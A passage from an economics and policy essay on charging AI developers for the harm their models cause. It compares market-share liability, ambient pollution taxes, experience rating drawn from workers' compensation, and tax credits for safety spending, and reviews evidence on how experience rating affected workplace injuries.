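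Some harm is joint. French courts used market shares in a case about noise around Orly airport, where they could not easily assess what each plane or airline contributed. A comparable AI harm might be machine-written product reviews from many models making all reviews less useful. In other cases the harm has a definite source, but the evidence is missing or too expensive to collect. A break-in by an AI agent usually involves a particular model, even if the victim never learns which one. With better records, such harm could be traced to its source instead of being shared by market share.

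The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two obstacles to tracing AI harm. It is hard to link an injury to a particular design choice, and responsibility is spread among developers, companies that build or deploy applications, and users. The first obstacle matters less for a levy than for a negligence lawsuit, because to charge a levy the government needs to know whose model was involved but not what was wrong with it. The second is more serious for a levy, because a developer and the company that deploys its model may both have been able to prevent the same accident.

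### Is market share a fair measure of harm?

The best-known legal use of market shares comes from the Supreme Court of California's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell's mother had taken DES, a synthetic estrogen sold to prevent miscarriages, and Sindell blamed the drug for her own malignant tumor. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula, and cancers linked to it took at least ten or twelve years to appear, so she could not identify who made the pills her mother took. The court let her sue companies that together had sold a "substantial share" of the drug. Each would pay its market share of the damages unless it proved that it could not have made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

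The majority expected each company to pay for roughly the harm its own pills had done. Justice Richardson objected in his dissent that a company might have to pay even when it probably did not cause the plaintiff's injury. This objection is serious in a lawsuit, which is supposed to match a victim with a wrongdoer, but it matters less for a levy, which is meant to match a firm's payments over a year to the harm it did that year.

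A company's market share matches its share of the harm fairly well when every unit of the product is equally dangerous. In *Accounting for Risk Disparity*, Grimm accepts the market-share rule for the drug DES, since companies could reduce the harm only by selling less. He rejects it for Factor VIII, a blood-clotting product for people with hemophilia. In the 1980s HIV contaminated some Factor VIII, and the danger depended on how each company chose donors and treated the blood. By 1986 some companies had almost eliminated the virus by screening donors and heating the product. Yet Hawaii's supreme court and a federal court in Florida both applied market-share liability to Factor VIII. In Grimm's example, a company that causes 95% of the injuries but has 10% of the market pays only 10% of the damages, and its more careful competitors pay the rest.

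Most courts have refused to extend the rule beyond DES. Grimm reports that they rejected it for asbestos, because its varieties differ too much, and for cigarettes, because smokers usually know their brand. New York went further than California on DES itself. In *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly*, its highest court made companies pay their share even if they could prove that the plaintiff's mother had not taken their pills. Hawaii adopted much the same rule for Factor VIII, so even a company that could prove its product was clean would have to pay.

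AI models resemble Factor VIII more than DES. In the previous section's example of two developers, one causes 1 of harm per unit and the other causes 7. If they sell equal amounts, a pooled levy charges both 4 per unit, as the flat tax did. The closest AI parallel to DES is probably a group of companies that all run the same open-weight model, but even they can differ in how they filter requests and monitor users.

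Grimm would let companies leave the case if they disprove causation, divide the damages among the rest by relative culpability, and give discounts to those that have reduced their risk. This would restore some reward for care. But it requires evidence about each company's safety, and the main reason for using market shares is that such evidence is lacking.

### Charging every firm for all of the harm

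The economist Bengt Holmström studied a similar problem inside companies. *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) describes it as how to pay team members when nobody can observe their individual effort, only what the team produces. If the members divide the proceeds, each gets only a fraction of what their extra effort earns. Holmström's 1982 solution was to drop the requirement that the payments add up to the team's proceeds.

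Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, applied this idea to chemicals that run off many farms into the same stream. The state measures pollution in the stream and charges every farm an "ambient tax" on the total. If all five developers in the earlier example faced such a tax, a safeguard that prevented $4 million of harm would save its buyer the full $4 million, and all five would invest. Segerson notes that the state would not have to monitor each farm, and farmers could choose their cheapest methods.

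One drawback is that the five developers together pay $500 million if the industry does $100 million of harm. Segerson's version reduces the bill by taxing only pollution above a target and paying the farms when pollution falls below it. Suppose the five safeguards would reduce the expected harm to $80 million, and the government makes that the target. If all five developers invest, they owe nothing on average, but each still saves a dollar for every dollar of harm it prevents.

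The payments could still be very large in any one year. If harm were $70 million, the government would owe each developer $10 million, or $50 million in total, even though harm was only $10 million below the target. Karp (1998), in *Nonpoint Source Pollution Taxes and Excessive Tax Burden*, doubts that firms could rely on a government to honor such a promise. If a rival's accident pushed harm to $130 million, each developer would owe $50 million, however careful it had been, which might bankrupt a startup. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams*, notes that Holmström's result does not generally hold when team members dislike risk.

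Karp adds that there must be few enough firms for each to see that it affects the total. Millions of drivers would treat such a tax as a fixed cost and drive as before. An ambient tax might therefore influence a handful of leading AI developers, but probably not the thousands of companies that build products on their models.

Karp also finds that the bill may be smaller than it looks if the government raises the tax rate when pollution exceeds a target and lowers it when pollution falls short. A firm that pays on the whole industry's pollution has a strong reason to keep the rate down, so a low rate may be enough to reach the target. For example, his formulas allow a case with five firms in which the rate settles at 1 if each firm pays on the industry's total, or at 8.2 if each pays on its own pollution. Each firm pays less in the first case, because its own pollution is a fifth of the total,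 so a rate of 8.2 on its own pollution is equivalent to 1.64 on the total. The lower bill requires firms that are patient or a rate that adjusts quickly.

### Penalties, threats and collusion

A simpler scheme would fine every firm a fixed amount if the industry missed its target. Suppose meeting the target requires each of five developers to spend $1 million, and each pays a $2 million fine if they miss it. A developer will invest if it expects the other four to, but not if it expects even one of them to hold back, because its own spending would then be wasted. Everyone investing and nobody investing are therefore both stable outcomes. Segerson and Wu (2006), in *Nonpoint pollution control*, note that penalties of this kind have performed poorly in laboratory experiments. In their own model, an ambient tax that rises steadily with pollution has only one stable outcome, the efficient one.

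Segerson and Wu also study whether the threat of a tax can replace the tax itself. Farmers first get a chance to meet the target voluntarily, and the state imposes an ambient tax if they fail. The threat can work without the state ever collecting the tax, but some farmers may free-ride on others' efforts, or the group may miss the target. Segerson and Wu show that the state can prevent both problems if it can also tax the farmers for the period in which they missed the target. If a government gave AI developers a similar chance to regulate themselves, the developers would face the same temptation to free-ride, and the government would need to announce in advance that any later charge would cover the trial period.

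An ambient tax also gives firms a reason to collude. The five developers together pay $5 for each dollar of harm, so as a group they would gain by spending up to $5 to prevent it. They could also agree to sell less, which would raise their prices and reduce their tax. Suter, Vossler and colleagues (2008), in *Experiments on Damage-Based Ambient Taxes for Nonpoint Source Polluters*, found that participants kept emissions close to the ideal level when they could not communicate, but considerably below it when they could. Scaling the tax could correct this, but a government would need to know how well the firms were cooperating.

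Suter and colleagues also proposed dividing the ambient tax by the number of firms. Together, the firms then pay only once for the harm. But each is again tempted to free-ride, as under a pooled levy with equal shares, so this version needs cooperation to work. In an experiment described in *Nonpoint source pollution*, it reduced emissions when participants could talk freely. Developers might cooperate on safety in the same way under a pooled levy, although competitors that discuss how much to sell risk breaking antitrust law.

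### When sharing leads to too much care

Shared liability can also push firms to spend too much on safety. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter give the example of two factories beside a lake. Each can buy a filter for 6, and contamination causes harm of 10. If pollution from either factory is enough to contaminate the lake, preventing the harm takes both filters and costs 12, which is more than the harm itself. But if one factory installs a filter, the other becomes the only polluter and owes the full 10, so it installs one too. If the filters cost 4 and 8 instead, the factory with the cheaper filter buys it whatever the other does, and the other then buys one too.

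The example works only if a factory with a filter escapes liability. Under a levy divided strictly by market share, two factories of equal size would each pay 5 if the harm occurred, whether or not they had filters, so neither would buy one. Firms may take too much care when they can shift the bill to their rivals by being more careful than them.

*The Uneasy Case of Multiple Injurers' Liability* (Guttel and Leshem, 2014) analyzes a rule that divides damages by relative carelessness. Two manufacturers each supply one part of a product. Each part has a two-thirds chance of being defective, or one third if its maker takes care. An accident costs consumers 90. Suppose care costs 16 and a court divides the damages in proportion to each part's chance of being defective.

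If an accident happens whenever either part is defective, the expected harm is 80 when neither maker takes care, 70 when one does and 50 when both do. Care by both costs 32 and prevents only 30 of harm, so society would be better off without it. But a maker that takes care alone reduces its expected cost from 40 to about 39.3, because its rival then bears most of the expected harm. The rival then does better by taking care as well, and each has an expected cost of 41.

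If an accident requires both parts to be defective, the same rule leads to too little care. The expected harm is 40 when neither maker takes care and 20 when one does, so it would be better for society if one of them spent the 16 on care. But doing so would raise that maker's own expected cost from 20 to about 22.7, so neither takes care.

In AI, it seems possible for one firm's precautions to make another's either more useful or less. If a criminal whom one developer turns away can use a rival's model, blocking him prevents little harm until the rivals block him too. But if one developer's report to the police would stop him, further reports add little. A levy that charges firms according to their relative safety could therefore encourage them to spend too much on blocking criminals and too little on reporting them.

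## How a levy can follow a firm's safety record

When the government can trace some of the harm to particular firms, it can charge each firm partly at the industry's average rate and partly according to the firm's own safety record, rather than dividing the whole bill by market share. Insurers call this experience rating. US employers pay for workers' compensation, the insurance that covers injuries at work, under such plans, and an AI levy would involve most of the same design choices.

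### The rating formula

A simple version of the formula is

$$\text{levy} = \text{base} \times \left[1 + Z\left(\frac{A}{E} - 1\right)\right].$$

The base is what the firm would pay at the industry's average rate. *A* is the harm on the firm's record, and *E* is the harm that an average firm of its size would have caused over the same period. *Z* is the credibility weight, a number from 0 to 1 that determines how much the record counts. If *Z* is 0, the record has no effect on the levy, as with the flat tax, and if *Z* is 1, a firm that caused half the expected harm pays half the base.

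Suppose the developer whose AI leads to 100 break-ins and $50 million of damage a year is average for its size, so that its base is $50 million. The $10 million monitoring system would reduce the break-ins to 40, and *A*/*E* to 0.4. With a weight of 0.3, the levy falls to $41 million. The developer saves $9 million in levy and another $3 million from fewer lawsuits and lost customers, so the system is now worth buying.

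The $9 million is 30% of the $30 million of harm that the system prevents. When the base equals the expected harm, the formula simplifies to *ZA* + (1 − *Z*)*E*, so each extra dollar of harm raises the levy by *Z* dollars. Most plans average the firm's harm over three past years, which spreads this increase over three years, with about a third of *Z* dollars added to the levy in each, before discounting.

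A large firm bears somewhat more than *Z*, because its accidents also raise the industry average from which the government calculates *E*. If the firm has a market share of *s*, it bears

$$Z + (1-Z)s$$

of each extra dollar. With a weight of 0.3 and a fifth of the market, this comes to 44 cents, compared with 20 cents under a pooled levy. A startup with 1% of the market and a weight of 0.05 would bear only about 6 cents.

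### Why small firms' records count for less

The developer in the example expects 300 break-ins over three years. Chance alone would typically move that number by about 17, so a count of 200 is strong evidence that the developer is safer than average. A startup small enough to expect one break-in over three years has a 37% chance of having none if it is average, and a 14% chance even if it is twice as dangerous. A clean record therefore reveals little about the startup's safety.

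NCCI's *ABCs of Experience Rating*, a guide from the organization that calculates employers' ratings in most US states, gives the same reason. A small employer may go years without a claim and then have one injury that costs many times its total premiums. The rating plan therefore reduces both the penalty for the injury and the reward for the claim-free years.

Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *WSR 25-24-041* (2025) sets out the state's weights for 2026. The state divides the cost of each claim into a primary part, which is the first portion, and an excess part. For employers with expected losses of up to $6,150 over three years, the weights are 12% on primary losses and 7% on excess losses. The weights rise with expected losses, reaching 100% and 86% for employers that expect about $2.6 million or more.

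NCCI gives primary losses more weight because the number of accidents predicts future costs better than the size of any one accident. It expects an employer with ten $5,000 losses to cost more in future than a similar employer with one $50,000 loss. In its worked example, an employer's total losses are 43% below expectation, but it still pays the average rate because its primary losses are 22% above expectation. The figures imply that an extra dollar of loss counts for about 79 cents in the primary part of a claim and 11 cents in the excess part. An AI levy that copied this split would depend mostly on the number of incidents, and a developer with few small incidents could look safe even if its models carried a serious risk of disaster.

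These weights are meant to predict an employer's costs, not to give it the best incentive. With a weight of 1, a startup would pay the full $500,000 for a break-in that was mostly bad luck. Such charges would be right on average, and the startup would take into account all the harm it might do, as under strict liability. The main objection is that the charge could bankrupt the startup. The largest AI developers face little risk of this, so a levy meant to encourage safety could reasonably give them weights close to 1, even for kinds of harm where a predictive formula would set a lower weight.

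### Caps, delays and growth

Rating plans also limit how much a bad accident can cost an employer. Washington counts no more than $398,730 of any claim, so a $2 million claim has the same effect on an employer's rating as a $500,000 one. Under the state's formula, either claim would add about $352,000 to the weighted losses of the largest employers and about $31,000 to those of the smallest.

Other plans cap the surcharge itself. The North Carolina Rate Bureau's *Overview and Instructions for Experience Modification Calculation* gives a ceiling that rises with an employer's expected losses. An employer with $10,000 of expected losses can pay at most about 1.45 times the average rate, while one with $100,000 can pay up to 4.6 times. Such limits protect small firms from ruin, but a firm that has reached its ceiling has less reason to prevent the next accident.

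In Ontario, the Workplace Safety and Insurance Board (WSIB) also limits how fast rates can change. WSIB's *Employer level premium rate setting* describes a series of rates about 5% apart and generally lets an employer move at most three steps a year. A large employer paying the average rate would need eight years to reach the highest rate, roughly three times the average, even if its record justified that rate from the start. The smallest employers' rates can rise only about 34% above the average. WSIB considers six years of claims, giving more weight to the latest three, and excludes diseases that appear long after exposure, such as lung disease from asbestos. A similar exclusion for AI would leave out any harm that surfaces years after a developer releases a model.

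Delay weakens the incentive even without a cap. Under NCCI's schedule, injuries on a policy that began in January 2019 affect the employer's premium from January 2021 through 2023, so the extra payments come about two, three and four years after the injury. A firm that discounts future money at 10% a year values a dollar paid on this schedule at about 75 cents. The monitoring system's $9 million saving is then worth only $6.8 million. Adding the $3 million from other sources gives $9.8 million, just short of the $10 million cost, so the developer would no longer buy the system.

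Growth has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer with an expected harm of $10 million a year causes $3 million more harm than expected over three years, which raises *A*/*E* to 1.1. With a weight of 0.3, the extra harm adds $300,000 to its annual levy. If the developer has since quadrupled in size, its base is $40 million and the same record adds $1.2 million. A startup that expects to grow quickly therefore has more reason to protect its record than its low weight suggests, if it plans that far ahead.

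A developer might try to escape a bad record by moving a risky model into a new company. NCCI generally transfers a business's record to its new owner and combines the records of businesses under common majority ownership. An AI levy would need a similar rule.

### Adjusting the bill afterwards

Retrospective rating shortens the delay by basing a firm's premium for a year on that year's losses. Under the Washington State Department of Labor and Industries' *WAC 296-17B-010*, an employer first pays the standard premium for the year. The state later recalculates the premium from that year's claims, and refunds the difference or charges more. According to *WAC 296-17B-400*, it does this three times, about 9, 21 and 33 months after the year ends, as the cost of the injuries becomes clearer.

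The department's *Refund/Assessment Summary* covers 25 employers that enrolled individually in July 2023. At the first calculation, 22 of them together got back 41% of their standard premiums, and the other three owed 53% more. Employers that expect few claims have the most reason to enroll, so the refunds do not prove that the scheme prevented injuries. Employers can also enroll as a group and have the state assess their losses together, which brings back some of the free-riding found under a pooled levy.

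Retrospective rating seems well suited to AI because developers often replace their models. Under an ordinary three-year window, a company's rate could still reflect a model it withdrew two years ago, so the company could be charged a low rate on a new and more dangerous model. Under retrospective rating, its levy would reflect the models it sold that year. The main drawback is that the company may have spent the money, or gone out of business, by the time the final bill arrives. The government could reduce this problem by collecting a high rate first and refunding the firms that turn out to be safe.

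### How a rated levy changes competition

In the earlier example of two competing developers, the price is 100 minus their total sales, each unit costs 10 to produce, and a safety measure adds 3 per unit. With a flat tax of 12, neither firm invests in the measure. Suppose it cuts a firm's harm per unit from 12 to 4. The government still charges both firms 12 if their records match, but if one is safer, it charges that firm 6 and the other 18. The formula gives these rates when *Z* is 1, because the safer firm's harm of 4 is half the two firms' average of 8, and the other firm's harm of 12 is one and a half times that average.

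A firm that invests alone now has a unit cost of 19, including safety and the levy, while its rival's is 28. The investing firm sells 30 units and earns 900, and the rival sells 21 and earns 441. If both firms invest, each earns 625, and if neither does, each earns 676. A firm therefore earns more by investing, whether its rival invests (625 rather than 441) or not (900 rather than 676). Both firms invest, although each would earn more if neither did.

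In this example, firms buy the safety measure only if the weight *Z* is above one third. If *Z* is 0.3, the two rates are 10.2 and 13.8. A firm that invests alone then earns about 666, less than the 676 it earns when neither invests, so neither firm buys the measure.

A lower rate for the safer firm may also have side effects in a race to build more capable models. In *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, Jensen (2023) finds that subsidizing a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but subsidizing one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often be harmful. The finding is about subsidies, but a levy discount also lowers one competitor's costs.

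### Comparing firms with each other or with a fixed standard

The rates of 6, 12 and 18 illustrate relative rating, where a firm's charge depends on how its record compares with its competitors'. Under absolute rating, the charge depends only on the firm's own record. In this example, the government would charge 12 per unit to a firm without the safety measure and 4 to a firm with it. The table shows each firm's profit.

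| Charge per unit | Neither invests | Firm that invests alone | Its rival | Both invest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat: 12 | 676 | 576 | 729 | 625 |
| Relative: 12 if records match, otherwise 6 and 18 | 676 | 900 | 441 | 625 |
| Absolute: 12 without the measure, 4 with it | 676 | 860 | 592 | 765 |

Both absolute and relative rating lead both firms to invest, but only absolute rating leaves the firms better off. Absolute rating also lowers the price customers pay from 48 to about 45, while relative rating raises it to 50. The treasury's revenue falls from 624 to about 221 under absolute rating but only to 600 under relative rating, so a government that relies on the levy to fund a jobs program would be tempted to choose relative rating.

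Relative rating gives the firms in this example a reason to agree to neglect safety, because they earn more when neither invests. It also discourages them from sharing what they know about safety. If the only firm using a safety measure taught its rival to use it too, the first firm's profit would fall from 900 to 625 under relative rating, and from 860 to 765 under absolute rating.

Relative rating can also make firms spend too much on safety. If a safety measure lowers a firm's own rate by 6 and raises its rival's by 6, the firm would pay up to 9 per unit for it, because harming its rival is worth another 3 to the firm. But the measure prevents only 8 of harm per unit, which is exactly what a firm would be willing to pay under absolute rating.

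Relative rating is easier to set up, though, because the government does not have to decide in advance how much harm a careful developer would cause. It also cancels out bad luck that affects all developers. If hackers discover a trick that doubles every developer's break-ins, relative rates stay the same, whereas absolute rates would double, which may be appropriate if AI use has become more dangerous.

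Workers' compensation compares employers with one another, but an industry usually has so many employers that no single one affects the average much. Washington also recalculates its average rates every year, so premiums can fall when a whole industry becomes safer. This recalculation would matter much more in AI, which has only a few large developers. The figure of 44 cents applies if total charges follow the industry's harm. If the levy had to raise a fixed sum each year, the same firm would bear only 24 cents of each extra dollar of harm, and its rivals' combined bills would fall by the same amount.

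### Rewarding safety spending

A developer's safety record improves only after its models have had time to cause less harm. Several proposals would instead pay developers for safety work as they do it. In *Racing to Safety* (2026), the legal scholars Eyal-Cohen and Arbel say AI companies spend tens to hundreds of times as much on capabilities as on safety. They want the tax code to make safety research profitable without making other AI research unprofitable.

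An earlier draft contains four proposals, according to its abstract in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* and a review by Narotzki. The first would give tax credits and faster write-offs for verifiable safety spending, such as staff training or research on making systems behave as intended. It is modeled on the US tax credit for developing drugs for rare diseases. The second would give a credit to customers who buy AI that meets recognized safety standards. The third would impose rising penalties on unsafe developers, including tax surcharges and the recovery of past tax benefits after a serious failure. The fourth would spend the penalty money on independent safety research.

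The customer credit resembles an output levy in reverse. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel 2026) suggests a credit of, say, 10% on each token from a certified provider. In the two-firm example, where the price is about 50, customers would pay about 5 more per unit for a certified service, which is more than the 3 that safety costs. But the credit would also make AI cheaper to use, and certified AI still does some harm to outsiders. A levy with a lower rate for certified providers could give the same reward without subsidizing that harm.

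Only the penalties depend on what a developer's AI does, and recovering past benefits is a weak form of experience rating. A developer that had claimed $10 million in credits would repay at most $10 million, whether its failure did $20 million of damage or $2 billion, and one that had never claimed a credit would repay nothing.

### A 25% credit

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a simpler plan in *AI Security Tax Incentive*, a 25% tax credit for research on AI security and responsible development. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more on this research than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public policy for managing the risks of its models. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it. Axios' *Tech advocates push AI tax incentive in reconciliation* (March 2025) reported that the group was about to lobby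 Republicans to include the credit in that year's budget package.

It is unclear whether the 25% credit would be worth a full 25% of a developer's spending. In *AI Security Tax Incentives*, Haykel explains the group's plan with a fictional developer that spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel describes a quarter of that, $10 million, as income the developer would not have to pay tax on. At the federal corporate tax rate of 21%, this would save the developer $2.1 million, or about 5% of its spending. An ordinary 25% credit would save it the full $10 million.

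Haykel's example also applies the 25% to all spending, not only the increase. A developer that spent $40 million last year would get nothing for spending the same again, but would qualify on the full amount by spending one dollar more. Since a large increase makes next year's requirement harder to meet, the developer would do best to raise its budget very slightly each year. Paying only for the increase would not fully solve this, because an extra dollar this year would earn 25 cents now but could cost 25 cents next year by raising the baseline.

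Even a full 25% credit would not make the monitoring system worth buying for the developer in the break-in example. The developer would receive $2.5 million and save $3 million in lawsuits and lost customers, a total of $5.5 million, but the system costs $10 million. The credit would have to be at least 70% for the developer to break even. The system might not qualify anyway, because the credit is for research and the developer would use the system to protect its everyday operations.

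### Should the government pay for effort or results?

A developer receives a credit for effort soon after doing the work and does not lose it through bad luck. A startup receives the same percentage as a large company. The credit can also reward work to prevent disasters that have never happened, which a levy based on past harm cannot do.

The drawback of a credit is that it depends on how much safety work costs, however little the work achieves. Suppose a developer can prevent the same 60 break-ins either with the $10 million monitoring system or by restricting a risky feature, which would cost it $8 million in lost sales. A 25% credit reduces the developer's cost for the monitoring system to $7.5 million but leaves the cost of the restriction at $8 million. If the developer has to do one or the other, it will choose monitoring, even though monitoring costs more before the credit. Under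 an experience-rated levy, both methods improve the developer's record equally, so it has a reason to choose the restriction, which is cheaper.

A credit also requires officials to decide what counts as safety. According to Faivre and Cen, one advantage of taxes is that they can put a price on something measurable without setting technical requirements for AI or settling disputed definitions. A safety credit gives up much of that advantage. Narotzki notes that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge AI companies' claims, and that accepted measures of AI safety do not yet exist. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel would start with broad categories of spending that officials can verify, then refine the categories later.

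Broad categories make it easier to relabel ordinary work as safety work. Arbel says the two are hard to tell apart because many safety benchmarks improve as models become more capable, and he calls this the most serious objection to safety subsidies. He relies partly on audits to prevent abuse. He also argues that companies already have every incentive to invest in capabilities, so risking their reputations to divert a modest safety subsidy to that purpose would make no sense.

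This reply is not very convincing, because a company can claim the credit for work it would have done anyway, without diverting any money. Suppose a developer spends $40 million on safety and $4 billion on other research. If it reclassifies 1% of the other research as safety, it doubles its reported safety spending, passes the test of spending more than last year, and collects another $10 million from a full 25% credit, all without doing any new safety work. The categories that Americans for Responsible Innovation lists include research on how people and AI work together, which many companies would do just to improve their products. The requirement to publish findings should expose the worst cases, though companies could withhold details for security reasons.

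Relabeling research would not lower a company's experience-rated levy, because it does not prevent break-ins. But a company could improve its record by hiding incidents. NCCI's plan counts only 30% of a claim for medical costs alone, so that employers have less reason to leave small injuries unreported. A levy on AI developers would need similar protection, and probably stronger, because the victims of a break-in may never learn which model was involved.

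The two approaches could work together for new firms. WSIB charges employers with less than 11 months of coverage the average rate for their industry. If an AI levy did the same, even a reckless developer would pay only the average rate on its first model. Inspectors could instead set the starting rate based on the precautions they find, and the developer's own record could gradually replace their judgment as the record grew long enough to trust. A company that exaggerated its precautions would then benefit only until its incidents began to affect its rate.

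## What experience-rated charges have done in other industries

In the two-developer example, an experience-rated levy leads both firms to buy the safety measure. Real firms may not notice their rating, or may find cheaper ways to improve it than preventing harm. Workers' compensation is the best place to check how firms respond, because governments have rated large employers for decades while leaving small ones on flat or nearly flat premiums. The research has two recurring problems. Claims count reported injuries, so they can fall without workplaces becoming safer. An employer's premium also tends to rise after an unusually bad year, when the next year would probably have been better even without the increase.

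### What happened to injuries

Ontario provides the closest parallel to replacing a flat levy with a rated one. Its forestry and construction industries moved from flat premiums to experience rating in 1984. Bruce and Atkins estimated that the change cut the rate of fatal injuries by 41% in forestry and 20% in construction, according to the research review in Lengagne's *Workers Compensation Insurance* (2014). Employers can hardly conceal a death, so the drop was probably real, though other changes in the same years may explain part of it. Lengagne also describes Durbin and Butler's finding that workplace fatality rates in US states between 1983 and 1992 fell significantly after states introduced experience rating and deductibles, which make an employer pay the first part of each claim.

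In *Promoting Safety through Workers' Compensation*, Moore and Viscusi (1989) estimated that US workplace fatality rates would be over 20% higher without workers' compensation. They combined a 1982 household survey with new federal data on deaths at work and examined how fatality rates varied with the benefits available to injured workers. The estimate covers the whole insurance system, so it does not isolate the effect of experience rating.

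Comparing large and small firms is one way to isolate the effect of experience rating, because large firms' premiums depend more on their own injury records. In *Workers' Compensation Insurance, Experience-Rating, and Occupational Injuries*, Ruser (1985) reasoned that higher benefits can lead workers to claim more, but also make injuries more expensive for employers whose premiums follow their records. Higher benefits should therefore raise injury rates less in large firms. Ruser tested this prediction in 25 US manufacturing industries, and Lengagne counts the results as evidence that rating reduces injuries. Among other studies that compared large and small firms, Worrall and Butler found that reported injuries fell more in large firms when compensation costs rose, but Chelius and Smith found no effect of rating.

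More recently, Huet-Vaughn and Benzarti (2020), in *Modern US Workers' Compensation and Work-Related Injury*, examined nine kinds of reform that made US states' benefits more or less generous, and found no resulting change in workplace injuries. It would be a coincidence if the two effects in Ruser's theory had canceled out for all nine. If neither workers nor employers respond much to benefits, researchers cannot learn much about rating by comparing benefit levels.

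French law allows a better comparison because its premium rules differed by region. In most of France, firms with 20 to 49 employees paid premiums based partly on their own accident records, whose weight rose with firm size from 0 to 22%. In three eastern departments, firms of the same size paid a flat rate for their line of business. *Dans les petites entreprises, la tarification à l'expérience contribue à diminuer les accidents du travail* (Lengagne, 2018) compared the two areas, using firms with 10 to 20 employees, which paid flat rates everywhere, to adjust for other regional differences. After this adjustment, flat-rate firms with 21 to 34 employees had 4 more accidents a year per 1,000 workers than rated firms of the same size, and those with 35 to 49 had 8.7 more. In the eastern departments, accident rates were also lower among firms with 50 or more employees, which did pay rated premiums.

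These firms responded to fairly small weights. In a sector where the average premium is 3.5% of payroll, a firm with 49 employees would pay about 3% if it had no accidents and about 5% if it had a poor record. Their response is encouraging for an AI levy, because startups would have low weights too. France raised the weights for firms of this size by about ten percentage points in 2018, and Lengagne expected the increase to prevent another 5 accidents per 1,000 workers.

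Californian employers responded less. *Does Experience Rating Help Keep Workers Safe?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) covers 14,757 employers whose ratings went from better than average to worse than average, rising by an average of 34 percentage points. These employers' claims per dollar of payroll fell 3% more than those of other rated employers of similar size and industry in the first year of the new rating, and 8% more by the third. The researchers work for the organization that runs the state's rating plan.

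Luck accounted for a much larger change. Two years before the bad rating took effect, these employers' claims spiked to 200 per $100 million of payroll. A year later, still before the new rating, they had fallen to 121. A simple before-and-after comparison would have included that drop in the rating's effect, so Zhang and colleagues measured changes from the lower figure. Part of the remaining decline may also be luck, because these employers' claims were still more than a quarter above the other employers' at that point, after adjusting for size and industry, and may have been returning to normal.

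Both groups were already rated, so the comparison measures how firms respond to a worse rating but doesn't show what would happen without any rating. To study the effect of being rated at all, Zhang and colleagues compared 5,309 employers that had just qualified for rating with 2,644 that were slightly too small. Claims fell 17% more among the newly rated employers, but the difference was not statistically significant. A RAND study found that losses fell by 6% to 9% among California businesses that became experience-rated, according to the trade publication WorkCompCentral.

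Construction firms responded most strongly to a worse rating. By the third year, their claims had fallen 15% more than those of comparable builders. Some construction projects accept bids only from firms whose rating is below a set level, and a rating of 125% or more may trigger a safety inspection. A bad rating can therefore cost a builder much more than the higher premium. If large customers refused to buy AI from developers with poor ratings, a levy could likewise influence developers more than its rates alone would.

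Employers with payrolls under $360,000 hardly responded. This is consistent with the French result, because a firm with 20 to 49 employees would usually have a larger payroll.

*Update on a systematic literature review on the effectiveness of experience rating* (Tompa, Cullen and McLeod, 2012) found "moderate evidence" from six studies that introducing experience rating is associated with fewer injuries. It also found moderate evidence, from seven studies, that stronger experience rating is associated with fewer and less severe injuries.

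### Fewer injuries or fewer claims?

An employer can also lower its premium by discouraging workers from filing claims, or by contesting the claims they file. Hyatt and Thomason surveyed firms in British Columbia in the 1990s. According to Lengagne's 2014 review, employers in the survey who knew about experience rating were 26 percentage points more likely to invest in prevention than those who did not, and 19 points more likely to have controls on accident reports and claims. Safety-minded employers may be better informed about insurance, so the survey does not prove that rating caused either difference, but it suggests that many firms both invest in prevention and try to control claims.

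Minor injuries are the easiest to hide, so if employers were mainly suppressing claims, minor claims should fall most. The table compares the French and Californian results with those from British Columbia (*Experience Rating, Work Injuries and Benefit Costs*, 2006) and Ontario (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, *Financial incentives in workers' compensation*, 2012).

| Comparison | Minor injuries | More serious injuries |
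|---|---|---|
| British Columbia, after rating began in 1986 | Fewer claims for medical care only | Fewer short-term disability claims |
| France, small firms with and without rating | No change in accidents causing one day off work | Fewer accidents causing longer absences |
| California, third year after a worse rating | All claims down 8% | Claims for lost work time down 11% |
| Ontario, firms with stronger and weaker rating, 1998–2007 | More claims without lost time | Fewer claims with lost time |

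The pattern in British Columbia could reflect either safer workplaces or suppressed claims. Suppression is a less likely explanation for the French and Californian results, since workers who miss weeks of pay have a strong reason to claim. But the French result is also slightly odd if workplaces became safer, because most precautions would prevent some minor accidents as well. Firms may have concentrated on the hazards that cause long absences. They may also have avoided hiring people in poor health, which Lengagne could not rule out.

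Ontario's results point to a third possibility. The total number of claims did not change significantly, but more of them involved no lost time. Tompa and colleagues conclude that stronger rating mainly led firms to limit the consequences of injuries, for example by getting people back to work sooner. An employer can avoid an expensive claim by giving an injured worker light duties the next day. This may suit the worker, or the employer may be pressing them to return too early. Washington State's labor department, L&I, encourages firms to keep injured workers on salary so that the firms keep their discount for having no lost-time claims.

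Ontario greatly strengthened experience rating in workers' compensation for all firms in 2004. *Financial incentives of experience rating in workers' compensation* (Tompa, Hogg-Johnson and colleagues, 2013) covers 21,558 firms from 1998 to 2007. After the change, claim rates were lower for almost every type of injury examined, but the declines followed existing trends, so the reform may have contributed little to them. Some types of claim responded to rating only in some periods, which Tompa and colleagues take as a sign that firms may have been managing claims and costs.

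Asking workers directly about their injuries avoids this problem, since an employer cannot improve that measure by contesting claims. Lengagne did this in the 2014 paper, using a survey of more than 10,400 French employees. In industrial and construction sectors where premiums had risen by over 5% in a year, the share of workers who reported an injury was about 22% lower than in sectors where premiums had risen by 2% to 5%.

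This comparison is between whole sectors, and two of its findings do not fit the theory well. The difference was larger in sectors with many small firms, even though small firms paid mostly flat rates. Tiring postures and movements were also less common in sectors where premiums had fallen or barely risen than in sectors where premiums had risen by 2% to 5%. Lengagne takes this to mean that firms do not become less careful when their premiums fall, but the sectors may have differed in other ways.

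Workers' compensation usually pays without anyone having to prove fault, but Mansfield (2012) argues that experience rating makes fault matter again, because employers who face a penalty challenge claims. The investigations and legal disputes that follow cost both sides money. Mansfield adds that economists often leave open whether claims fall because workplaces are safer or because claims are being suppressed.

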